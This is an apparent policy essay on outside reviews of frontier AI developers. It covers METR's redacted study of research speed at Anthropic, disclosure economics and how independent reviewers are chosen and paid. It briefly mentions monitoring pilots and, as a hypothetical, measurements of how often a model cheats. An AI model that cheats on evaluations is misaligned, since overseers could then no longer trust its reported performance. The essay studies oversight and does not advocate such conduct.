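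METR's approach allows a developer to make redactions, but METR wants at least the right to tell the public whether the developer did so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also has a more demanding goal of transparency about evidence, which means that the public can assess the evidence and draw its own conclusions. A report can easily meet the minimum without giving the public enough evidence to do this.

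Anthropic announced its terms with METR the next day. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or its own practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. In the monitoring pilot, it could not have done this without breaking its agreement. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits.

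These terms belong to a system of three tiers that Anthropic is developing.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (SecureBio) | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information than in tier 1 | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge this publicly |
| 3 (METR) | Roughly what an employee gets | Similar to tier 2 |

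The rights in tiers 2 and 3 are much stronger than those in tier 1, yet Anthropic could describe a reviewer in any of the three as an independent evaluator. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's permission to publish its review. A favourable review could still be right, but readers could not tell whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one.

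OpenAI's agreements followed on 16 November. Under Apollo Research's terms, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and produce two public reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

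Under a separate rule for conversations with staff, Apollo can't publish anything it learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This protects OpenAI from a reviewer who misunderstands a casual remark. But what employees say in private may be the best evidence of a problem nobody has written down, and Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation to publish it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the review's conclusions. Without that right, OpenAI could withhold an awkward statement without the public knowing, just by not answering.

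### METR's study of research speed at Anthropic

METR's study, published on 5 November 2026, had the widest gap so far between what a reviewer saw and what the public could read. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR had exceptional access compared with earlier reviews. thezvi quotes METR's list of what it could see, which includes test scores for unreleased models, measures of how efficiently Anthropic trains them, the computing power used in different areas, and which staff had contributed to which advances. METR also saw internal surveys,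 records of how much code staff produced, and spending on AI agents. Two Anthropic researchers met METR's team frequently and helped with the analysis.

METR's judgement already depended on partial evidence before Anthropic removed anything from the public version. METR's interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a small number of cases Anthropic withheld relevant information.

METR's main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

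The interval accounts for random variation in the data but not for every choice METR made in analysing it. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1, which is barely any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested this figure was lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, making the later improvement look bigger than it was, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

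METR's overall judgement was therefore less precise than "1.9". METR estimated a speed-up of about two, with a range of 1.3 to 3, on well-specified tasks relative to the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed the estimate to most of the staff on the project, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team.

Anthropic had previously published an estimate of about 1.7, and adding its newest internal models raised this to 1.9. Outsiders could not have reached the new figure from public models. thezvi says someone looking only at these could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, describes three of the unreleased internal models. Anthropic finished training them between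 July and October, and METR identifies them only by codenames.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, if Anthropic is now moving at twice its old speed, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. METR called the 80% figure substantially uncertain and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

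Employees' own estimates were far higher. On average, people using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure employees had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These estimates came from informal Slack polls and interviews. They don't necessarily contradict a twofold speed-up, because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. But people may also exaggerate, and METR found the answers hard to interpret.

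### What readers could and could not check

The full report METR gave Anthropic ran to about 100 pages, and the public version omits most of the evidence METR valued most. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said it had described every redaction important to its conclusions, either in this table or elsewhere in the text. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

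The published findings and thezvi's account show how much detail survived on the main subjects.

| Evidence METR saw | What the public version contains |
|---|---|
| Test scores for unreleased models | The 1.9-fold estimate and its interval, with codenames for the models |
| Figures on training compute | A statement that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration |
| Staff surveys | Average self-reported gains in productivity |
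| About 15 interviews | A general finding that AI mostly assists researchers and does not yet do much research alone |
| Evidence on bottlenecks | METR's conclusion, without the analysis behind it |
| A detailed list of the data METR received | A shorter summary |

The missing analysis of bottlenecks may be the most serious gap. A bottleneck is anything scarce enough to hold up progress, such as computing power for experiments or new training data. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, which suggests that research could accelerate further. But it said that its understanding had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and that it was not confident in its current assessment. Readers can't see that detail, so they can't judge whether METR's latest view is more reliable than its earlier ones.

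A reader could also easily disagree with the main estimate based on the public evidence. METR might have overestimated the acceleration if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, or because AECI concentrates on tasks with answers that are easy to check. It might also have underestimated the acceleration, since some growth rates seemed to have risen again recently. METR could weigh these possibilities against private evidence, but a reader can only accept its judgement or rely on the partial evidence in the table.

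METR acknowledged that the report did not meet its own standard for transparency about evidence, and that the public had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal for such important questions. Of the four tests of a redaction, scope and materiality are easy to apply here. Anthropic removed a great deal, and some of METR's conclusions depended on what was removed. Whether the redactions were right depends on whether the reasons for them justify withholding so much.

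### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' replies

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions on the day METR published. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, he said METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions. He accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he thought it would be wrong to reveal exactly what was driving the speed-up, because the information was commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He called it a tradeoff and said Anthropic was still considering the pros and cons.

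The argument that publication could give other developers a roadmap is better than the usual appeal to trade secrets. If a way of using AI agents doubles the pace of research, publishing it could lead every other developer to copy it. Secrecy would then benefit the public as well as Anthropic. But both interests would justify the same redactions, so nobody outside can tell which one was the reason for a redaction in a close case.

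The argument for redaction is strongest for methods and for details of which investments paid off. It is weaker for estimates of how fast progress is, since knowing that a competitor has doubled its speed doesn't tell you how to do the same. Yet NDTV reports that the redactions limited how detailed METR's estimates of the acceleration could be. A detailed breakdown could reveal where the gains came from, which may justify the redactions, but readers can't verify that.

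thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions and called Anthropic's use of them aggressive, but accepted them if they were the price of getting a report at all. He also praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation. He backed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena the company, and wanted legislators to see the full report. That would separate the two things that McCandlish's argument treats together, since a committee could examine the evidence without handing it to Anthropic's competitors, provided that its members kept it confidential.

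Brinsa (2026) makes a criticism that is harder to answer. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* compares Anthropic's public statement in August, that the speed-up was still below a factor of two, with the private version of the same risk report. In the private version, Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

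The public statement was a fair summary of Anthropic's best guess, but it left out the uncertainty about whether the figure was below a factor of two, the level at which Anthropic's early-warning threshold applied. Protecting trade secrets doesn't seem to explain the omission, because admitting that the figure might be slightly above two would not help anyone build a better model. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR could say this publicly because Anthropic had let it read the private version and describe the difference.

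## Does credibility require full disclosure?

Few people outside Anthropic and METR will ever see the private version of the risk report, so everyone else has to decide how far to take METR's word for it. A sceptic might reason like this:

1. Readers can't check evidence they can't see.
2. A developer that withholds evidence may be hiding bad news.
3. An opinion that rests on withheld evidence therefore deserves little trust.

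This argument confuses reliability with credibility. An opinion is reliable if it is likely to be right, and credible if people outside the review have good reason to believe it. A reviewer can be right for reasons that nobody else can examine, and publishing hundreds of pages of evidence doesn't guarantee that the reviewer's opinion is correct.

### Checking an opinion without the evidence

If a developer removes the figures behind an estimate, readers can't redo the calculation, but they can still check whether the published reasoning is coherent and compare the conclusion with public tests of the same models. They can also check predictions against later events. For example, METR foresaw no significant bottleneck in Anthropic's research over the next 12 months. If progress stalls in 2027, readers will have reason to doubt METR's judgement even if they haven't seen the redacted material.

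A reviewer's track record is much less useful for judging their estimates of rare disasters. Suppose a reviewer puts the risk from each of ten models at 1%. If that is right, there is a 90% chance that none of the ten causes a disaster. If the true risk is 5%, the chance is still 60%. Ten releases without a disaster therefore do little to distinguish a good reviewer from one who underestimates the risk by a factor of five.

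Readers may be unable to check evidence even when it is published. Brundage and colleagues think transparency alone can't produce well-founded trust in frontier developers, partly because interpreting the details takes expert judgement. A hospital choosing an AI system could do little with 10,000 published transcripts except ask an expert to read them, and it would then rely on that expert much as it would have relied on the original reviewer. But publication would let the hospital choose from more experts, including some to whom the developer would never have given access.

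### Why silence should look suspicious

The standard economic result on the link between withholding evidence and hiding bad news comes from Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*. In Milgrom's version, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He can conceal any of them or describe them vaguely, but he can't lie, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising. The buyer knows that the salesman wants to sell as much as possible.

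Suppose an AI developer's evidence implies a 1%, 5% or 20% risk of a serious accident. Readers know that these three levels are equally likely, but they don't know which is true. The developer wants readers to think the risk is as low as possible, and it can publish its evidence for free.

1. If every developer kept quiet, readers would assume the average risk, 8.7%. A developer whose evidence implies 1% would look better if it published, so it does.
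2. Readers now know that a silent developer's evidence implies either 5% or 20%, which averages 12.5%. A developer at 5% would look better if it published, so it does too.
3. Only developers at 20% are left, so readers take silence to mean 20%.

Economists call this process "unravelling". By the end of it, a developer with the worst evidence gains nothing by hiding it.

Milgrom's proof of the same result is shorter. A salesman never has to leave the buyer with a worse impression than his data justify, because he could always show all the data. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy will be right on average. If no product looks worse than it is and the average is right, none can look better than it is. Milgrom credits Grossman with essentially the same argument.

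The reasoning also applies to statements that are true but vague. Milgrom suggests that if a salesman claims his product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer might infer that it doesn't exceed the standard by much. A reader could have interpreted Anthropic's "less than two" the same way and correctly guessed that the company's own figure was close to two.

The result depends on an attentive audience, since a developer has no reason to publish good evidence if nobody will read it. The buyer must also know when something is missing. Milgrom points out that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Readers of a system card can't verify that the developer has done so.

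### When silence is innocent

Full unravelling rarely happens in practice, and one explanation from economists is that disclosure can be costly. Bird, an economist at Tel Aviv University, traces this explanation to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983). In Verrecchia's model, as Zhu summarises it in *Discretionary Disclosure* (2015), a manager publishes only news that is better than some threshold. News below the threshold isn't good enough to justify the cost of publishing it.

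Publishing might hurt an AI developer by revealing a trade secret that competitors could copy. Suppose this harm is as bad for the developer as readers raising their estimate of the risk by 20 percentage points. Even a developer whose risk is 1% then stays silent, because publishing could lower readers' estimate by at most 19 points. No developer publishes, so readers keep their original estimate of 8.7%. The table shows what happens when publishing does less harm.

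| Cost of publishing, in points of perceived risk | Who publishes | What readers should infer from silence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Developers at 1% and 5% | 20% |
| 10 | Developers at 1% and 5%, only those at 1%, or nobody | 20%, 12.5% or 8.7% |
| 20 | Nobody | 8.7% |

In the middle row, the outcome depends on what readers expect. If they assume that a silent developer is at 20%, a developer at 5% can gain 15 points by publishing, which exceeds the cost of 10. If they assume 8.7%, even a developer at 1% would gain only 7.7 points, so it stays silent. Both expectations are self-fulfilling, so suspicious readers can get more evidence from developers than trusting readers can, as long as publishing isn't too costly.

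People may also stay silent because they have nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts whose disclosure would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. One explanation is that investors don't know whether a manager has any news, so they can't distinguish a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has none.

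Suppose half of developers never ran the relevant test and so have nothing to publish. Developers that ran it and found a risk of 1% or 5% still publish, while those that found 20% stay silent. For each developer hiding a 20% result, three others are silent because they have no evidence, and their average risk is 8.7%. Readers should therefore estimate a silent developer's risk at 11.5%, so a developer that knows its risk is 20% looks much safer than it is if it stays silent.

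A reviewer could fix this simply by publishing a list of the tests the developer ran, without the results. Readers would then know which developers were withholding results. If publishing those results cost little, unravelling could start again.

Readers and reviewers can also run out of time, as many of the reviewers with a week or less probably did. In Milgrom's paper, when a buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, the salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Suppose a developer has 12 measurements of how often its model cheats and shows a hurried reader three of them, 1%, 2% and 4%. The reader should assume that the other nine are 4% or higher, but can only do this if they know that there are 12.

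*No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) studies companies that investors can sue for failing to disclose bad news. The threat of a lawsuit makes them less likely to hide problems, so investors can find silence reassuring, and companies have less need to announce good news. Marinovic and Varas think stricter law may be an efficient way to get information to investors, particularly when the information is proprietary. Most outside reviews of AI are voluntary and carry few penalties for leaving something out, so readers can't take the same reassurance from a developer's silence.

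A developer that withholds evidence may be hiding bad news. How likely this is depends on the drawbacks of publishing, whether readers know the evidence exists, and what happens to developers that hide problems.

### People trust silence too much

People may not treat silence as suspicious even when they should. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or stay silent. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the receiver guessed high.

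If everyone reasoned as Milgrom's buyer and salesman do, senders would report every number above 1, and receivers would take silence to mean 1. A receiver who ignored the sender's motives would guess 3, the average of all five numbers. If senders hid only 1s and 2s, the best guess would be 1.5.

Senders reported high numbers and withheld low ones, but they withheld more than the theory predicts. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they thought receivers would guess, and their expectations were right on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, so senders with low numbers could profit by keeping quiet.

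People who read AI safety disclosures get very little of this feedback. A receiver in a laboratory can play many rounds and learn what senders usually hide by staying silent, but a customer who reads a system card may never learn what the developer left out. Serious accidents may also be too rare for anyone to learn from them in time. A game played for small sums is only rough evidence of how professionals behave, and an insurer or a regulator would probably be more careful than most receivers were. But developers have reason to expect the wider public to be lenient.

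An article on VoxEU, a site where economists write about policy, concludes from this experiment that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". A reviewer is well placed to help because they can see what is missing and tell readers.

### What a reviewer can add

The unravelling argument assumes that companies can prove what they claim. Asseyer and Weksler point out that in many markets this proof comes from certifiers, who check a product against a standard and give the seller a certificate, label or rating. A reviewer of an AI system can similarly verify the figures a developer publishes, and can also confirm that the figures kept secret wouldn't change the conclusion.

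How much this helps depends on whether the reviewer would have spoken up. Suppose the withheld material has a 20% chance of overturning a reassuring conclusion, and the reviewer never raises a false alarm.

| If the material would overturn the conclusion | Chance that it does, after the reviewer raises no objection |
|---|---|
| The reviewer would notice and tell readers 90% of the time | 2.4% |
| The reviewer would notice and tell readers 50% of the time | 11% |
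| The reviewer has agreed never to discuss redactions | 20% |

If a reviewer can't object in public, readers learn nothing from the lack of an objection, however good the reviewer is. The right to object publicly is therefore valuable even if the reviewer never uses it, because it gives readers a reason to be reassured when the reviewer doesn't object.

A reviewer could make this kind of assurance more precise by giving a number. "Nothing in the redacted material would put the risk above 10%" is more useful than "no redaction was material", since readers may disagree about what counts as material. In the example with three levels of risk, the numerical assurance would leave only 1% and 5% as possibilities and lower readers' estimate from 8.7% to 3%, without revealing any of the evidence.

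But a certifier may choose to reveal much less than this. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies certifiers that can learn everything about a product and then decide what to tell buyers. In some markets, a certifier with no competitors earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

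Suppose developers can't prove anything themselves, and a single certifier passes everyone whose risk is 20% or less. In the example, that is every developer, so a pass leaves readers' risk estimate at 8.7%. But if readers assume the worst about anyone without a certificate, they will put the risk of a developer that refuses one at 20%. Every developer would then give up as much as an 11.3-point drop in perceived risk is worth to it, in exchange for a certificate that contains no information.

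Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full revelation. A developer at 1% doesn't want readers to confuse it with one at 20%, so it has a reason to switch to a certifier that reports exact figures. Competition may not help much in AI, where there are so few reviewers.

Real certifiers often reveal little. *Coarse Grades* notes that pass/fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory, which tests electrical goods, typically keep the exact results confidential. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard for low energy use, while the EnergyGuide label, which is compulsory for large appliances, gives each appliance's exact energy use and expected cost. A voluntary scheme has to attract companies, and a company with a mediocre result may accept a pass mark but refuse a published score. Publishing a vague opinion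 on ten developers might therefore protect people better than publishing a detailed opinion on only the two safest.

But a vague opinion gives developers less reason to improve. If a reviewer called every model "low risk", a developer that halved its risk would get no credit for it. Lizzeri's original model takes quality as given, but developers decide how much to spend on safety. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (2001), Albano and Lizzeri let the seller choose quality. They find that a certifier raises quality by informing buyers, though not to the level sellers would choose if buyers knew everything. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) likewise concludes that a certifier has to reveal something to give producers an incentive to improve.

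Lizzeri's model of a profit-seeking monopolist fits METR poorly, since METR is a nonprofit and usually publishes far more than a pass mark. The model is more useful as a warning about one-line endorsements, because a certificate that nobody fails can read the same as one based on a thorough investigation.

### Secrecy and openness

Developers' reasons for secrecy are partly commercial. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Even a single improvement can be valuable, such as FlashAttention, a more efficient way of doing one of the main calculations in a language model, with a claimed 7.6-fold speed-up. OpenAI described the design of GPT-3 in some detail but omitted such details from its GPT-4 report, citing "the competitive landscape".

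Details of a model's safeguards could also help attackers. Bucknall and colleagues add that safeguards are commercially valuable, because a company with better ones can release models it would otherwise have to hold back. A developer may therefore have two reasons to hide what a safety reviewer most wants to discuss. Secrecy can also protect the public by keeping the AI race from speeding up, as Anthropic argued when it defended its redactions to METR's November study.

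Openness can catch reviewers' mistakes as well as developers'. METR found the error in Anthropic's "0 of 16" survey result only because it asked about details that Anthropic hadn't published. METR presumably makes mistakes too, and other experts can't find them in evidence they never see. Brundage and colleagues complain that the public information about most assessments rarely reveals whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings. Openness also helps other developers, who may have the same faulty monitor or training bug. The people who would suffer in a disaster also have a fair claim to know how likely one is.

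Full publication would damage reviews that depend on secret test questions. When the organisers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test assessed OpenAI's o3, they used only their "semi-private" questions and kept the fully private set away from OpenAI's servers. If they had published all the questions, the test would have been useless for the next model.

The best reasons for secrecy apply to methods, such as how to train a model, defeat a filter or build a weapon. They apply much less to results, such as how often a model misbehaved, how uncertain the estimate is, or which tests the developer ran. If an exact result, such as a monitor's miss rate, might help an attacker, a rounded figure would usually be enough for readers. A developer that withholds both its methods and its results should give the public a separate reason for each.

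### Arrangements short of full publication

Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems. Brundage and colleagues think AI developers could use similar arrangements, with a redacted report for the public and the full report for the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. The board and executives may find the full report useful, but they work for the developer or its owners, so the public gets little reassurance from their access to it.

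| Arrangement | Who can check the withheld evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Marked redactions | Nobody new, but readers can see where the gaps are | The contents stay secret |
| Full report to a government body | Officials with the right clearance and expertise | The public must trust the officials |
| Second reviewer | Another expert team | Few teams are qualified, and they may share blind spots |
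| Delayed release | Everyone, eventually | Too late to affect decisions about the model |

Marked redactions are the easiest option. A black bar shows that evidence exists without revealing what it is. This addresses the problem Dye identified, because a developer that withholds evidence can no longer pass for one with nothing to report. Giving a reason for each redaction would help more, since readers may worry less about a removed customer name than about a removed failure rate. A developer could still leave evidence out of the document altogether, so marked redactions work best alongside a list of everything the reviewer saw.

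**Disclosure to government** gives the evidence to someone who may be able to act on it. Staff at UK AISI and CAISI could probably understand an unredacted report, and could compare several developers. But Brundage and colleagues don't want society to rely entirely on governments for technical expertise. A government may also have reasons to withhold what it learns, such as wanting to use the model for defence or to stay ahead of another country.

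A second reviewer is the most direct check on the first. In the example where a reviewer would notice and report a serious problem 90% of the time, the lack of an objection left a 2.4% chance that the withheld material would overturn the conclusion. If a second team that was equally likely to notice and report a problem also read everything and raised no objection, the chance would fall to about 0.25%. That assumes the teams make independent mistakes. METR and Redwood Research have done several investigations together, so a reader might worry that they think alike.

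Brundage and colleagues propose a related body, a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the one that oversees accountants in the United States. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could punish bad auditors by withdrawing their accreditation. It would check how reviewers work in general, which would need fewer experts than repeating each review.

Delayed release suits secrets that lose their value over time. If computing needs halve every eight months, ordinary progress would let competitors match a secret method that cuts those needs in half after about eight months. A delay of a year or two would then protect much of the method's value, though a developer with many such secrets might be further ahead. Details of a monitoring flaw could be published as soon as the developer had fixed it, but instructions for making a weapon may never be safe to publish.

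The developer would probably have replaced the model by the time a delayed report appeared. But a reviewer who knows that other experts will eventually read all the evidence has a strong reason to be careful. The reviewer could also publish a digital fingerprint of the full report straight away, so that anyone could confirm that nobody had changed the report when it came out.

A developer could combine these arrangements by marking its redactions on the day of publication, letting a government institute and a second reviewer read the full text, and releasing most of it after 18 months. Most of the secrets would be protected for as long as they mattered commercially, and the original reviewer would no longer be the only outsider who knew what the redactions covered.

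### What reliability and credibility each need

The reliability of a reviewer's opinion depends mainly on what the developer shows the reviewer. Reviewers need to see the evidence that bears on their conclusion, and they need a complete list of the evidence so they can choose what to examine. Publishing all the evidence a reviewer saw won't make the opinion much better if the developer chose that evidence. A reviewer who has seen everything important can give a reliable opinion even when the evidence stays secret, although other experts then can't correct it.

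For a review to be credible, the public needs to know how it worked, including how long it took, what the developer refused to show, who decided what to redact and why, how uncertain the conclusion is, and whether the reviewer was free to object. None of this reveals a training method. The review is also much more credible if someone independent of both the developer and the reviewer has read the full evidence, because otherwise the public has to rely on one organisation's word.

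The sceptic's conclusion is therefore too broad. Readers should give little weight to an opinion if the developer chose what the reviewer saw, or if the reviewer wasn't allowed to say what was missing. OpenAI's monitoring pilot fell short on the right to discuss redactions. METR's November study of Anthropic did much better, but readers still have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that METR found ambiguous. Anthropic could ease that problem without publishing anything more by letting a second team read the full report and say publicly whether it agrees.

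## Who chooses, pays and can remove the reviewer

If Anthropic asked a second team to read METR's full report, it would probably choose the team itself. Readers would want to know why Anthropic picked those people, who was paying them, and what they stood to lose by disagreeing. Calling the team "independent" wouldn't answer these questions, because a reviewer can be independent of a developer in some ways but not others.

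### The parts of neutrality

| Part | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Selection | Who picks the reviewer, and can the developer reject members of the team? |
| Payment | Who pays for the work, and could the amount depend on the findings? |
| Other business | Do the reviewer and the developer also buy from each other or sell together? |
| Future access | Can the developer end the review early, or refuse the next one? |
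| Method | Who decides which questions to ask and which tests to run? |
| Background and beliefs | Do the reviewer and the developer's staff share friends, training and assumptions? |

Letting a developer choose its reviewer can bias what the public hears, even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose three teams would put the risk from a model at 1%, 3% and 8%, because they interpret ambiguous evidence differently. A developer that knows their reputations can hire the first team, and the public hears 1%. If someone picked the team at random, the public would hear 4% on average.

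Beliefs that reviewers share with developers are probably the hardest problem to fix. If a reviewer and a developer's safety staff both worry mainly about models escaping human control, they may both overlook a danger that neither finds interesting. Strong beliefs can also make a reviewer too harsh, since someone who has spent years warning about AI disasters may read an odd transcript as a sign of one. NPR notes that evaluators can also have personal connections to the companies they assess.

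### How an unpaid reviewer can still be dependent

A nonprofit reviewer could take no money from developers and still depend on them. Donors might fund its salaries generously because it is one of the few groups that can test unreleased models. But if three developers provided those models, along with free computing, any of them could withdraw its support at any time.

A nonprofit reviewer might understate a problem even if nobody has paid or threatened its staff. Suppose it finds a problem in one model and isn't sure how serious it is. If its report is blunt, it might lose access to that developer's next model, which will be more capable and perhaps more dangerous. Its staff could sincerely believe that the public is better off if they describe this problem mildly, stay on good terms with the developer and catch a bigger problem next year.

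Mild wording can make favourable reviews much less reliable. Suppose the nonprofit reviews 100 models, 10 of which have a serious hazard. It notices eight of the 10 and never raises a false alarm. If it reports all eight, 92 models get a favourable review, and two of them (2.2%) are hazardous. If it persuades itself to drop four of those warnings, 96 models get a favourable review, and six of them (6.3%) are hazardous. A model with a favourable review is then almost three times as likely to be hazardous, though the nonprofit's tests are as good as before.

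METR has described a similar pressure on itself. According to NPR, it disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of companies' products "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". The need for good relations also influenced the terms of its Frontier Risk Report. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

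A reviewer can test a model without the developer's cooperation if the model's weights are public. METR marks most of the model evaluations on its website as partnerships, but it tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involvement. As long as DeepSeek kept publishing its weights, it couldn't have punished METR for a harsh report by withholding its next model. The most capable models, which are the most important to review, are mostly closed, so reviewers depend on developers for access to them.

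### When Gujarat stopped factories choosing their auditors

The best evidence on who chooses and pays the reviewer comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat required many of its more polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system in a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator.

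The experiment covered 473 factories. About half carried on as before, and the researchers changed several things for the rest:

1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed fee high enough to cover proper measurements.
3. They sent other engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, they also tied auditors' pay to accuracy.

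Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. According to the repeat measurements, the true share was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just low enough to put the factory within the limit.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limits. The improvement also appeared among auditors who worked under both systems, so replacing bad auditors with good ones can't fully explain it. The factories then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average (a fifth of the typical variation between factories). The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts.

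Copying these changes might not improve reviews of AI systems by 80%. The researchers changed selection, payment and checking together, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed. Before the changes, the auditors were commercial firms competing for factories' business, while METR takes no fee. The factories also had a reason to clean up once the readings were accurate, because the regulator could punish them, but an AI developer can ignore an accurate report.

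AI risk is also much harder to measure than smoke. An engineer can check a smoke reading with a second instrument in the same chimney and compare it with a legal limit. Repeating METR's study of research speed at Anthropic would take a second team months, and that team might reach a different answer for good reasons.

Still, the experiment shows how badly a review system can fail when the subject picks and pays the reviewer, even on something as simple as a smoke reading. Vaguer judgements make it easier for a reviewer to favour the client without lying outright. Random re-checking may be the easiest part to copy. A second team that re-read 5% of the transcripts behind a review would catch some mistakes, and the first team would know beforehand that some of its work would be checked.

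### The rules reviewers set themselves

METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access and tokens (the units of text that developers charge for). METR also says that it takes no other payment from AI companies or their employees, and that it chooses its own research methods.

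METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 without pay in September 2026. Anthropic could still review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final version, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The evaluation covered only whether the model could speed up AI research, and METR said it had not assessed whether the model follows its intended goals.

SecureBio, by contrast, asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and does other assessments without funding. It refuses funding that depends on the results, and doesn't let developers exercise organisational or financial control over its work. It also publishes its own report alongside the developer's when public disclosure is appropriate, so that the developer can't quote its findings out of context.

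SecureBio helped write AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum. The standard notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio got four business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra and disclosed the shortfall. A voluntary standard therefore can't secure better terms for a reviewer, though it can show readers that a developer offered poor ones.

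The evaluators' open letter of 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), deals with conflicts of interest more directly. Under its conditions, an organisation that embeds evaluators should:

- not belong to a frontier AI company or let one govern it
- have no other significant commercial business with the companies
- accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings
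- disclose possible conflicts and keep full editorial control

The letter doesn't object to developers paying reviewers, but even a flat fee can depend on the findings in practice. If a developer pays every reviewer $500,000 whatever they conclude, but rehires only those whose reviews were favorable, a reviewer's next $500,000 depends on this year's conclusion. The rule on payment wouldn't cover this, or a developer that rewarded an unpaid reviewer with better access.

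The letter also calls on companies to host several evaluators with different expertise and viewpoints, and to let them publish their disagreements with each other and with company staff. This is the only condition in the letter that would do much to counter shared beliefs.

The people behind these rules have their own interests. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the Forum, is also head of governance at Transluce, and a ban on other commercial business would rule out some of the large consulting firms that Transluce might compete with. The ban is still sensible, and auditing has a similar rule. Listed companies in the United States also pay their own auditors, but a 2002 law bars those auditors from selling them many kinds of consulting.

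### Anthropic's choice of Faculty

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, whether or not other companies did the same. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that such evaluators should have the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who assess similar risks. If the developer turns down a request, it should give the evaluators a specific reason.

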